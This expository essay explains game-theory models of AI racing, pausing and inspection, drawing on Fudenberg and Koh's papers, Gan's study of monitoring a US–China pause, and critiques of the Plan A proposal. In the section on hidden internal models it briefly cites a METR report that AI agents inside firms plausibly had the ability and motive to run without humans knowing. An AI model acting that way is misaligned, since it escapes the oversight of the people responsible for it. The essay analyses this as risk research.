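The main example has a constant hazard, with r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. If the unit of time is a year, a race that continues will end in disaster after one year on average. Since λ is already greater than α, both firms would stop at once if news were instant. (These numbers break the paper's own condition that r exceed α − β, but the calculations below do not depend on it.)

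As multiples of current annual profit, a firm's prospects are worth the following:

- **Both stop now:** 1/r = 10.
- **Both race forever:** 1/(r + λ − α + β), or about 1.18. Profit grows at α − β, but the firm discounts it at r and may lose it at any moment.
- **It stops and its rival never does:** 1/(r + λ + β), or about 0.74. Its technology stands still, its rival erodes its profit, and the risk continues.
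- **It stops first and its rival stops on hearing of it:** (1 + ω/r)/(r + λ + β + ω). It is exposed in the same way until the news arrives, after which its future is worth 1/r.

Stopping first beats racing forever if

(1 + ω/r)/(r + λ + β + ω) > 1/(r + λ − α + β).

Multiplying out and cancelling gives

ω > rα/(λ − α + β).

In the example, the threshold is 0.05/0.75 = 1/15, a mean lag of 15 years. Disaster is due in one year, so at this threshold it comes before the news 15 times out of 16. Stopping first still breaks even because a safe future is worth more than eight times as much as a race.

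The longest mean lag the threshold allows falls from 15 years to 3 if r is 0.5, and to 7 if λ is 0.6. More danger makes stopping first more attractive, because a firm that races forever faces the hazard indefinitely, while one that stops faces it only until its rival hears that it has stopped. A higher β, the damage each firm's progress does to the other, has the same effect.

If news is slower than the threshold, rational firms may race until disaster or stop together, since both are equilibria. In the first, each firm expects the other to race until it hears that its rival has stopped, and that news takes too long to make stopping first worthwhile. In the second, each firm is sure that the other will stop today, so it gets 10 by stopping too and less by carrying on.

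If news is faster than the threshold, the firms in the example eventually stop in every equilibrium. They may still delay in a war of attrition, because each would rather stop second and keep the lead. Fast news shortens this delay because the lead a firm can gain by holding out is roughly proportional to the mean lag, while each further day of joint racing reduces each firm's payoff by about the same amount however fast the news is. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the firms go past the ceiling by an expected amount of order 1/ω at most.

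This guarantee can still allow a long delay before the firms stop. In the example, the paper's formula for limiting the delay applies only if ω is above about 18, a mean lag of less than three weeks. At an ω of 100, when news takes less than four days on average, the formula still allows the race to last about two months on average, with up to an 18% chance of disaster. The actual delay may be much shorter, since the formula covers the worst equilibrium and uses rough approximations. But for a mean lag between three weeks and 15 years, the paper proves only that the firms stop, without limiting how long they take.

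### When the rival may never stop

In the model, more transparency can undo restraint if trust is low, although the newsletter Import AI (2026) summarized the paper as offering two ingredients for a successful slowdown, trust and transparency.

To study trust, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm is either rational, with the payoffs above, or a "crazy" type that never stops. They define trust as the odds that a rival is rational, so odds of 0.09 mean a probability of about 8%. A firm that sincerely believed the technology was safe would also refuse to stop, so trust here includes confidence that the rival sees the danger.

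Rational firms can stop in two ways. They can both stop on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. An agreed date creates a new temptation, which is to race past it and stop only when news confirms that the rival has stopped. If the rival did stop, waiting for confirmation is worth

(1 + ω/r)/(r + λ − α + ω),

which is less than 10 because the firm keeps the risk alive while it waits. If the rival is crazy, the firm that waits never stops, and gets 1.18 instead of 0.74.

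At odds of 0.09, a rational firm's choices are worth the following:

| News rate (mean lag) | Stop on the agreed date | Wait for confirmation | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (4 years) | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 (1 year) | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 2 (6 months) | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

When news takes four years to arrive, both firms will stop on the agreed date, since waiting for confirmation that the other has stopped would mean years of extra risk. When it takes one year, each would rather wait, but if both wait, neither ever stops. Neither firm gains by stopping first, so every equilibrium ends in disaster. When news takes six months, stopping first is better than racing forever.

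The agreed date fails once ω exceeds about 0.43, but stopping first becomes worthwhile only above about 1.79. These firms therefore do worse when news takes two years to arrive on average than when it takes three.

Two thresholds separate three zones of trust. For an agreed date to hold, the odds that the rival is rational must be at least

0.44/(10 − value of waiting for confirmation),

where 0.44 is what a firm loses by stopping if its rival never does. For stopping first to be worthwhile, the odds must be at least

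0.44/(value of stopping first against a rational rival − 1.18).

Faster news raises the first threshold and lowers the second. As long as the first is the lower of the two, the zones are as follows:

- **Low trust (below both thresholds).** No firm ever stops, in any equilibrium.
- **Medium trust (between them).** Rational firms may stop on an agreed date, but racing forever is also an equilibrium.
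- **High trust (above both).** Two rational firms are unlikely to race forever, because each would gain by stopping first if it expected the other to hold out. The chance that they do is at most the square of the second threshold divided by the actual odds. At an ω of 2 and even odds, this is (0.086/1)², or 0.7%.

If news is fast enough for the second threshold to fall below the first, the medium zone disappears.

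High trust does not make the race safe. If each of the two firms has a 50% chance of being crazy, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them is, and a crazy firm races until disaster whatever the other does.

More transparency does harm only within a limited range of trust. In the example, faster news can make disaster inevitable only if each firm thinks its rival is between about 7% and 12% likely to be rational. Above 12%, stopping first is already worthwhile by the time faster news undermines an agreed date. Below 5%, no one will stop, however fast news travels. These figures are low because a safe future is worth much more than a race. If r is 0.5, the harmful range is 22% to 36%, and below 16% no speed of news is enough.

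The result is a reason for caution about modest improvements in monitoring between rivals who barely trust each other, though not a general argument against monitoring. Such improvements may mean that a rival loses little by waiting, without making it safe to stop first.

### If the danger outlasts the race

All these results assume that risk comes from developing the technology and ends when development stops. This assumption fits dangers such as losing control of a new system during training, but not dangers from systems already in use, such as misuse of a public model.

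In an extension, Fudenberg and Koh let the hazard stay at the level it had reached when the last firm stopped. A firm then faces the existing risk whether it stops or not, so only the added risk counts against continuing. With λ′ for the speed at which the hazard is rising, the ceiling is now the point where

α ≤ λ′/(r + λ).

This reverses the main example. The hazard there is constant, so λ′ is zero and neither firm would ever stop, even with instant news. They would not stop either if the hazard grew exponentially at a rate of 0.4, however high it became, because the right-hand side would always be below 0.4, while α is 0.5.

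High existing risk also makes firms less careful, because a firm that will probably not survive for long has little future profit to protect. A step forward that adds 0.01 to the permanent hazard lowers a firm's expected future profits by about 5% when the hazard is 0.1, but by only 1% when it is 0.9.

The ceiling also rises if each active firm adds to the danger, to the point where the hazard from one firm alone reaches α. If two firms create twice the hazard of one, they may continue until their joint hazard is 1 instead of 0.5. If one firm stopped first, the other could carry on more safely, and Fudenberg and Koh conjecture that this could encourage that firm to race for longer.

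### More firms, restarts and false news

The number of firms does not matter when they observe each other instantly, but it can matter a great deal when they take even a short time to react. In *Dynamic coordination games*, Gale (1995) studied players who each decide when to make an irreversible investment that pays only if enough others invest. Everyone sees every move but can respond only in the next period. Delay disappears as the reaction time shrinks to zero if the number of players is fixed. But if the reaction time is fixed, delay grows in proportion to the number of players in some equilibria.

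Suppose eight players must invest before investment pays, and all expect to invest in period 8. If one invests in period 1, the others can still wait until period 8, so the early mover gains nothing. If each period is three months, everyone waits 21 months for something they could have done at once. Gale also showed that with enough players, there is an equilibrium in which nobody ever invests. The game doesn't include a disaster, which would make waiting more harmful, but it suggests that results for two firms are too optimistic for an industry with many firms.

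The assumption that firms stop for good is also doubtful for AI developers, who could usually restart. If they can, the ceiling no longer holds. Threats to resume racing could keep a race going beyond it or support an earlier stop that is better for both firms. In a later model, Fudenberg and Koh let firms change speed at any time. News of a stop would also be less informative, because a developer that has cancelled one training run may begin another next month. To show that it had stopped for good, it would have to give up the means to restart.

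Finally, a report that a rival has stopped may be false. Occasional mistakes would matter little with the example payoffs, because a firm that thought a report was only 50% likely to be true would still do better to stop (worth about 5.4) than to race forever (about 1.4). Deliberate deception is a more serious problem. A firm gains when its rival stops, so one that intends to keep racing has a good reason to fake a stop.

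## Slowing down when internal models stay hidden until release

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh studied firms whose only way to show restraint is to stop permanently. AI developers who call for restraint usually want something milder. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading AI developer Anthropic, argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Less than a month later, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh asked when two firms that care only about profit would keep to such a pace without a government forcing them to.

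### A race against safety research

Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a constant speed g, less than 1.

A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can occur only while the leading firm is above the threshold. The hazard λ depends on how far above it that firm is, and never falls as the distance grows. The firms can avoid the danger by pacing, which here means advancing along the threshold at speed g. If a firm goes above the threshold and then pauses, the danger lasts until safety research catches up. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, the danger ended as soon as both firms stopped.

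A firm's profit grows at a rate α when it races and shrinks at a rate β when its rival races. Slower speeds have proportionally smaller effects. Since α is larger than β, profits grow at α − β if both firms race and at g(α − β) if both pace. Suppose the firms are level and on the threshold, discount the future at a rate r, and face the same hazard however far above the threshold they go. As a multiple of current profit per unit of time, their prospects are then worth the following:

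- **Value of pacing:** 1/[r − g(α − β)]
- **Value of racing:** 1/[r − (α − β) + λ]

When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is under the rising one. In one of their examples, the effective hazard is 0.9, while the actual hazard starts at zero, reaches 0.9 after the firms have raced for 0.28 units of time, and keeps rising.

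### Why more danger makes restraint easier

Fudenberg and Koh first assume that each firm sees the other's capability at once. They look for Markov perfect equilibria, in which a firm's speed depends only on the current capabilities and the threshold, and is a best reply from every possible starting point. There are three regions:

- **Low hazard, below (1 − g)(α − β).** Always racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium keeps level firms pacing forever.
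- **Middle hazard, between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.** Always racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- **High hazard, above (1 − g)α.** Pacing is an equilibrium, and always racing is not.

The lower cut-off, (1 − g)(α − β), is the extra profit growth the firms gain by racing together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is smaller than this, racing together is worth more to both firms. Pacing then cannot last, because either firm can secure at least that value by racing, whatever its rival does. Its rival cannot overtake it, so its profit is at least as high as if both raced, and the danger is no greater.

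The upper cut-off, (1 − g)α, is the extra growth a firm gets from racing when its rival's speed stays the same. Above this level, speed is not worth the danger even to a firm acting alone, if its own slowdown would reduce the danger. A leader on the threshold then does better to pace until its rival catches up, even if that rival will never slow down.

The three regions correspond to the deadlock, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Let α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, which puts the cut-offs at 0.5 and 1. Suppose two level firms on the threshold make a single, permanent choice between pacing and racing, under a constant hazard. The payoffs below follow from the model's assumptions, though the comparison is not in the paper.

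| Hazard | Race alone | Both pace | Both race | Pace alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.29 | Deadlock |
| 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.27 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.2 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.24 | Stag hunt |

Greater danger lowers every payoff except the one firms get when they slow down together, so restraint becomes more attractive by comparison. But as in the earlier models of a shared catastrophe, even very high danger does not deter a firm from racing when it is level with a rival that always races, because slowing down would not make the frontier any safer.

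"Low" hazard means low compared with the growth of profits, and the risk can still be alarming. If the unit of time in the example is 18 months, r is 2 a year, and a firm that races while its rival stands still multiplies its profit by almost four in a year. The lower cut-off is then a 28% chance of disaster in each year of racing. Two such firms would race at any smaller risk, although racing forever would eventually end in disaster. The firms count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if they also counted the harm to others.

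Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cut-offs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4, because racing then adds less growth beyond what pacing allows. Patience has no effect on the cut-offs when the hazard is constant. When the hazard rises with distance, patient firms are more inclined to pace because they give more weight to the greater danger later.

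### Leaders, laggards and late starts

Pacing together requires a leader to give up its lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader may wait for it, race forever, or, if the hazard rises with distance, race a little further and then wait.

In one of the paper's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9 and α, β, r and g have the values above. The leader is on the threshold with a capability of 0.2, and its rival is at 0.1. The rival needs 0.2 units of time to catch up while the leader paces. If the rival then races on, waiting is worth 0.340 to the leader, which is less than the 0.345 from racing immediately. If the rival joins it in pacing, waiting is worth about 0.370. The leader's decision therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up.

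A leader that is too far ahead will not wait for its rival. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the paper's formulas imply that the leader races forever if the rival would need more than about 0.59 units of time to catch up (10 to 11 months if one unit is 18 months). Above the upper cut-off, a leader on the threshold will wait for any rival.

An agreement can also come too late. Two evenly matched firms above the threshold must first pause until safety research catches up, and they risk disaster while they wait. At the same hazard of 0.9, they prefer to race forever if the wait would exceed about 0.12 units of time, or just over two months. A greater hazard does not always make them more willing to agree, because it also makes the wait more dangerous.

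### What threats and turn-taking add

Firms that remember past conduct can also use trigger strategies, such as threatening to race forever after any breach. When firms see each other's progress immediately, this threat does not lower the cut-off for pacing. It still sustains pacing only if pacing is worth at least as much as mutual racing.

Some other results hold for every equilibrium in which firms may respond to past conduct. If the hazard is low and the firms discount the future heavily enough, two level firms on the threshold always race. With α at 2 and β at 1, this result requires r + λ to exceed 5, so it does not cover the example. Fudenberg and Koh also derive an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any given date when r exceeds α and g exceeds one half. A firm can always pause and leave control of the frontier to its rival, which has its own profits to protect. Each firm can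 therefore count on a minimum payoff, which rules out the most dangerous paths.

Cooperation between the firms does not necessarily make the technology safer. When the hazard is constant and in the middle region, and r + λ is below α, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns racing, one racing while the other waits, and both earn more than they would by pacing. The first turn already takes the technology past the safety threshold. This result does not apply to the example either, since r alone is larger than α there.

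### The payoff from racing in secret

In practice, developers have internal models that their rivals have not seen. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag, L, between developing a model and deploying it. A model earns profit and creates danger only once it is released, which is also when the rival learns of it. At the start, both firms have been pacing, and their released models are on the safety threshold.

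Suppose firms release models six months after building them, and one firm secretly starts to race in January. Until July it releases models that it built at the agreed pace, so its rival notices nothing. From July its releases run ahead of that pace, and the rival starts to race too. The rival's faster models do not come out until the following January, so the first firm's products pull ahead for six months. After that, the lead stops growing but never shrinks, because both firms are moving at full speed.

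The lasting lead is L(1 − g). If g is 0.5, a firm that races in secret for six months keeps a lead equal to the capability a firm gains in three months at full speed.

The deviator's payoff has two parts. Both start from the release of its first secretly built model, since nothing it does now can change its profits before then. With a constant hazard they are:

- **Before the rival's response reaches the market:** (1 − e^(−aL))/a, where a = r − α + βg + λ. The deviator's profit grows at α from its own racing and loses only βg to a rival that is still pacing. Discounting and the chance of disaster reduce the value of those profits.
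- **After the response:** e^(β(1−g)L) × e^(−bL)/b, where b = r − α + β + λ. Both firms now race, so profits grow at only α − β. The factor e^(β(1−g)L) is the permanent boost to the deviator's profits from its lead.

Pacing can survive if these two parts together are worth no more than the value of pacing. A longer lag always raises their total, because the deviator has longer to race unanswered and ends up with a bigger lead. Proposition 4 of the paper states what this means at each level of hazard:

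- **Low hazard.** No lag is short enough for pacing.
- **Middle hazard.** Pacing is an equilibrium up to a longest tolerable lag, at which deviating is worth exactly as much as pacing.
- **High hazard.** Pacing is an equilibrium at any lag.

At middle hazard, each firm paces as long as it has always paced and has seen no sign that its rival has raced. Otherwise it races forever. The threat to race forever is credible because racing is then the firm's best choice, whatever its rival may still be hiding.

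High hazard makes the threat unnecessary. When λ is at least (1 − g)α, a firm that raced while its rival paced forever would get 1/(r − α + βg + λ), which is no more than the value of pacing. Fudenberg and Koh's strategy in this case is to pace whatever happens. The result would also hold if the rival started racing once it discovered the deviation, which may seem more plausible, because racing first would then be worth even less.

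### How long a lag the firms can tolerate

Fudenberg and Koh give no numerical values for the longest tolerable lag. The figures below are a new calculation from their formula, not results in the paper. They use a constant hazard and the same values as before (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5), for which the longest lag is

−ln[0.8(1 − λ)(2 + λ)]/(1.5 + λ).

The value of pacing is 0.40 in every row.

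| Hazard | Value of racing | Value of racing if the rival never responds | Longest tolerable lag | Lag if the unit is 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 1.6 months |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 4.8 months |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 11 months |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.40 | no limit | no limit |

At a hazard of 0.75 and a lag of 0.27, the deviator gets 0.20 before the rival's response reaches the market and 0.20 afterwards. Together these equal the value of pacing. The deviator's lead of 0.13 makes its later profits about 14% higher than if the firms were level.

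Raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the tolerable lag seven times as long, and raising it to 1 removes the limit. In the earlier repeated games, only punishment by the rival deterred secret racing, but here the danger itself also deters it. Less punishment is therefore needed as the hazard approaches the upper cut-off.

Faster safety research has a similar effect. At a hazard of 0.75, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 lengthens the tolerable lag from about 5 months to 15, and lowering it to 0.4 shortens the lag to 2 months. Funding safety research could therefore help rivals keep to an agreement even if they learned nothing more about each other.

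Patience helps less than in the textbook game, where the longest lag grows without limit as r falls. A patient firm cares more about the race that would follow its deviation, but it also values a lasting lead more. At a hazard of 0.75, halving r from 3 to 1.5 raises the longest lag from 0.27 to 0.63. It cannot exceed about 1.15, because Fudenberg and Koh require r to be greater than α − β.

### Where the model is fragile

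Racing together is an equilibrium at every lag, even at high hazard. Without a lag, always racing is not an equilibrium at high hazard, but this difference comes from the test for equilibrium rather than from the lag. For the game with a lag, Fudenberg and Koh require only that a strategy be a best reply from the actual starting point, where the firms are level and a firm that slows down alone cannot reduce the danger. For the game without a lag, they also require it to be a best reply for a firm that is ahead, and a leader can make the race safer by slowing down. So at high hazard, level firms need no monitoring to deter cheating, but each still needs some reason to expect that the other will pace.

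The results with a lag assume that the firms start level. If one has a lead, it may prefer to race for the reasons already given. More competitors could also make restraint harder. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adding a third lab raises the share of computing power that each lab puts into capability research from 11% to 50%, because each has another rival to win the prize from. The shares may fall instead if each new lab adds a danger of its own. Because the labs in that model cannot respond to each other's conduct, the result suggests a stronger temptation to race but does not show that three labs could not keep an agreement.

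The example also assumes that both firms know the hazard, which no real developer does. A firm that thinks the hazard is 0.6 will pace only if the lag is under two months, even if the true hazard is 0.9 and it could safely tolerate a lag of 11 months. If it thinks the hazard is 0.4, it will race no matter how visible its rival is. Convincing evidence of danger may therefore encourage restraint as much as faster news about a rival.

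The firms measure each other's released models without error, so the model leaves out the cost of false alarms.

The analysis also assumes that a firm can't choose its lag. A real developer could hold back its best models for longer than usual to hide its progress. This would lose it some revenue, but having the option can only make deviation more attractive, so the lags in the table are probably too generous.

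The assumption that hidden models are harmless and useless until release is also doubtful. *Progress Report* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, concluded that AI agents inside leading companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running without humans knowing. If internal models are dangerous, a secret racer faces the risk sooner, which should discourage secret racing. But if the racer can use them to speed up its research, its lead will grow faster than L(1 − g), which should encourage it. We cannot tell from the model of the race which effect is larger.

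Proposition 4 also has a gap when the hazard rises with distance. The effective hazard may be below the upper cut-off while the hazard far above the threshold exceeds it. In that case, the proposition does not determine the longest lag that pacing can survive.

### The case for evaluators inside the firms

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before release. They suggest having outside evaluators such as METR work inside a firm and track its research. If an evaluator reported secret racing after one month instead of six, the rival could respond sooner, and the racing firm's lasting lead would be one sixth as large.

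The same formula applies if L is the time before the rival learns of the deviation, even if models still come out much later. The firms would therefore not have to release their models sooner and lose time they may need for safety tests. Evaluators could shorten the period of secrecy without shortening the tests.

Faster information can never make pacing harder in this model, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* it sometimes undermined an agreed stopping date. The results differ because firms here can resume racing to punish a breach, and learning of the breach earlier makes that punishment more effective.

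Transparency helps only at middle hazard. At low hazard, even full transparency cannot sustain pacing, and at high hazard, firms would not benefit from racing in secret anyway. At middle hazard, both firms need evaluators, because an evaluator in one firm does not deter the other. Racing remains an equilibrium even when both have them, so transparency makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

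Evaluators must also tell the rival enough for it to respond. They could avoid revealing trade secrets by, for example, reporting only whether a firm has kept to the agreed pace. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei's plan would give evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check whether a firm was keeping its safety commitments. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that Anthropic was giving evaluators this kind of access. Such access would shorten the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's sense only if the commitments included a limit on pace and rivals heard promptly of any breach.

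The gain from pacing may also be too small for a firm to risk letting evaluators in. In the example, pacing is worth only 10% more to each firm than racing when the hazard is 0.75, and 4% more when it is 0.6. A developer that expected to lose more than that from leaks through its evaluators would keep the evaluators out, even though racing would eventually end in disaster.

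## How much inspection a pause between two countries needs

Fudenberg and Koh's model does not include a cost for shortening the lag. In practice, inspecting another country is expensive because someone has to count its chips and audit its data centers. If the two countries share the expense, neither will pay more than the agreement is worth to it.

*AI 2040* (2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, sets out a detailed proposal for such an agreement, called Plan A. The group presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035, when AI is about as capable as top human experts, and resume development in 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace about 98.5%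 of existing ones and move them to data centers that both sides can audit.

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asked how much inspection such a pause would need and how long both countries would be willing to pay for it. In the main example, they would be willing to pay for about 19 months.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or picking up what the leader already knows.

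Diffusion slows as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to learn from the leader. Suppose the leader stands still, diffusion closes 13% of the remaining gap each month, and the follower's own research closes another 3.4% of the original gap each month. At its initial pace, the follower would catch up in six months, but it takes 12 because diffusion slows. Gan's full model also gives 12 months, with diffusion providing 81% of the follower's initial progress.

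Suppose both countries pause research but keep installing chips. The gap between them stays the same. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and four times the compute makes research twice as fast. So the later in the pause a follower secretly resumes research, the less time it takes to reach the leader's frozen position. It needs 12 months if it resumes at the start, 8.6 months if it resumes after a year, and 5.7 months if it resumes after two years.

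Gan uses the term "response window" for the time the leader has to respond to a breach. It equals the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own program. The main example sets the restart time at zero. A rule requiring inspectors to discover any breach within a year would be good enough on the first day of the pause, but a year later the follower could be ahead before the inspectors reported anything.

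### What deters a secret advance

Each country's payoffs are as follows:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Advance** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs assume that each country values survival at 1 and control of the technology at 4, and that it expects half of that control unless one side breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that achieves it.

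The game has four steps:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, both race.
2. If the follower accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance. Each then decides whether to pause or secretly advance.
3. If one country advances alone, inspectors discover it at a constant rate of m findings per month. They never raise a false alarm.
4. If the finding comes within the response window, the other country can restart, and both get 1.0. If it comes later or not at all, the breakout succeeds. The country that broke out gets 3.2 and the other 0.6.

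The threat to restart is believable because 1.0 is better than 0.6.

If a country that breaks out is caught in time with probability c, its expected payoff is 3.2 − 2.2c. This is no better than the 2.5 that pausing gives if c is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. In the textbook game's notation, the condition is c ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). The smallest discount factor δ that sustains restraint has the same formula because δ is the weight of the punished future in the deviator's payoff, the same role that the probability of punishment, c, plays here.

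Over a window of w months, the chance of at least one finding is 1 − e^(−mw). The least monitoring that deters a breakout is therefore

m = ln(2.2/1.5)/w = 0.383/w.

With a 12-month window, that is about 0.032 findings per month, so an advance could go on for 31 months on average before anyone found it. Because findings come at random, there is still a 32% chance of one within the 12 months, which is enough.

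### What the two countries will pay

A mutual pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. Gan assumes that monitoring costs each country 27 × m, where m is the number of findings per month. The highest rate either country will accept is therefore 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings per month, which means an average wait of 18 months for a finding.

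The least inspection that deters cheating, 0.383/w, equals the most the two countries will pay for, 0.056, when the window w is 6.89 months. The follower's window shrinks to that length in month 18.9.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Longest average wait that still deters (months) | Cost to each country | Value of pausing after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
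| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

In month 24, enough monitoring would still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race and get a payoff of 1.0 than pay for that monitoring. Racing is also an equilibrium in every earlier month, as in most of the models above.

### If a country breaks out anyway

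A small chance of being caught deters a country from breaking out of the pause because it would lose 1.5 if it failed and gain only 0.7 if it succeeded. The expected gain and loss balance at a 32% chance of failure, when each is about 0.48.

But a breakout would still have a 68% chance of succeeding. The monitoring deters a calculating government but does little to stop one that tries anyway, perhaps because it overrates its ability to hide. Lowering the chance of success to 10% would take about 0.19 findings per month at the start of the pause. That would cost each country 5.2, more than three times the 1.5 that the agreement is worth to it. Even if both countries spent the full 1.5 on monitoring from the first day, a breakout would succeed about half the time.

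Deterrence also depends on knowing how much the other side values a breakout. If a government valued success at 4 instead of 3.2, inspection would need a 50% chance of catching it. Gan's formulas imply that the countries could not afford that much inspection even at the start.

### Older inspection games

Game theorists have studied this kind of problem since the arms control debates of the 1960s. In *Inspection games in arms control* (1996), Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues describe a game between an inspector and an inspectee that may gain by breaking a treaty. The inspector looks for a scheme that makes complying with the treaty the inspectee's better choice. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) uses the same test as Gan, which is that inspections deter cheating if the inspectee expects to do worse by cheating than by complying.

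In these games, a great deal depends on when the inspector comes. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys models in which the inspector has only a few visits and must use them strategically. Krieger and colleagues presented one such game, in which the operator of a site knows how many inspections there will be and can watch them happen. After the last one, the operator can cheat safely, so the inspector must keep the timing unpredictable. Discovering a violation too late counts as a complete failure. Gan's model leaves out this problem because it assumes a constant rate of findings, so a cheat is never safe.

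The other difficulty is that inspection looks like a waste of money when it works. If nobody cheats, the inspector is tempted to save the expense, and then cheating becomes worthwhile again. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir describe a remedy in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. Gan's countries do this by paying for the monitoring in advance.

Gan adds a requirement of consent to the older games, in which the inspector's resources are usually given and only the inspectee can cheat. In Gan's version, both countries can cheat, and both must agree to commit resources to inspection. Gan counts only those resources, not the secrets that a country may lose by being inspected.

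### What makes the agreement last longer

Gan varied one assumption at a time, for a pause planned to last 36 months:

| Assumption | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 | never |
| Restarting takes one month | 7.9 | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.9 | 10.9 |
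| Both do the same safety research | 5.4 | 25.5 |
| Leader would get 55% of control in a race | 8.9 | 10.8 |
| Follower has the leader's compute | 6.9 | never |

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can hold in every month the game covers. The game applies only until month 31.8, after which the follower could no longer catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

Matched safety research makes a pause safer and gives each country more reason to keep to it. In the main example, the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. If the agreement commits it to the leader's program, the chance of a catastrophe with a 36-month pause falls by about a third in Gan's simulation, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Applying the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the game raises the value of pausing from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country is then less tempted to break out and willing to pay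 more to prevent a breakout. The agreement lasts longer than it would without matched research unless checking that research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

Rivals that are more alike need more inspection. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader does not depend on diffusion, and catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country will pay for unless monitoring becomes cheaper. If the two are also equally capable, a secret advance puts one ahead at once, so an agreement is possible only if a short lead is not decisive. The pause can hold until month 12.4 if a decisive lead is 12 months, but it can never begin if six months is enough.

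### Growing compute in Plan A

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) makes a related criticism of Plan A, but describes a case with much less time to respond. The plan holds back software while compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would happen about five times as fast with ten times the compute. An explosion that would otherwise take a year could therefore take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

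If the window were two weeks, no agreement would hold unless monitoring were about 15 times cheaper than Gan assumes. Compute grows by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year during Plan A's pause, compared with 4 in Gan's model, so the window would shrink more slowly. But the buildup before the pause would already have made it very short.

Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country keeps its data centers where the other can destroy them. If either breaches the pause, the data centers are destroyed. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out this threat, because it would lose its own data centers too, and the cheat might already have copied its models elsewhere. A threat to restart research, the response in Gan's game, is easier to believe but offers less protection against a very fast breakout.

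Forethought would prefer to freeze the supply of chips first and let software advance slowly. In Gan's model, that would stop the window from shrinking. But software leaks to hidden projects more easily than chips do, and Forethought accepts that raising capability through compute is probably safer in itself.

The danger from hidden projects depends on what they need to achieve. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the AI Futures Project's estimate that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute. Astral Codex Ten reports that a project with 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In Gan's model, the follower's own research is equivalent to only 1.7% of the leader's compute, but the follower succeeds within a year because it can copy the leader and only has to draw level.

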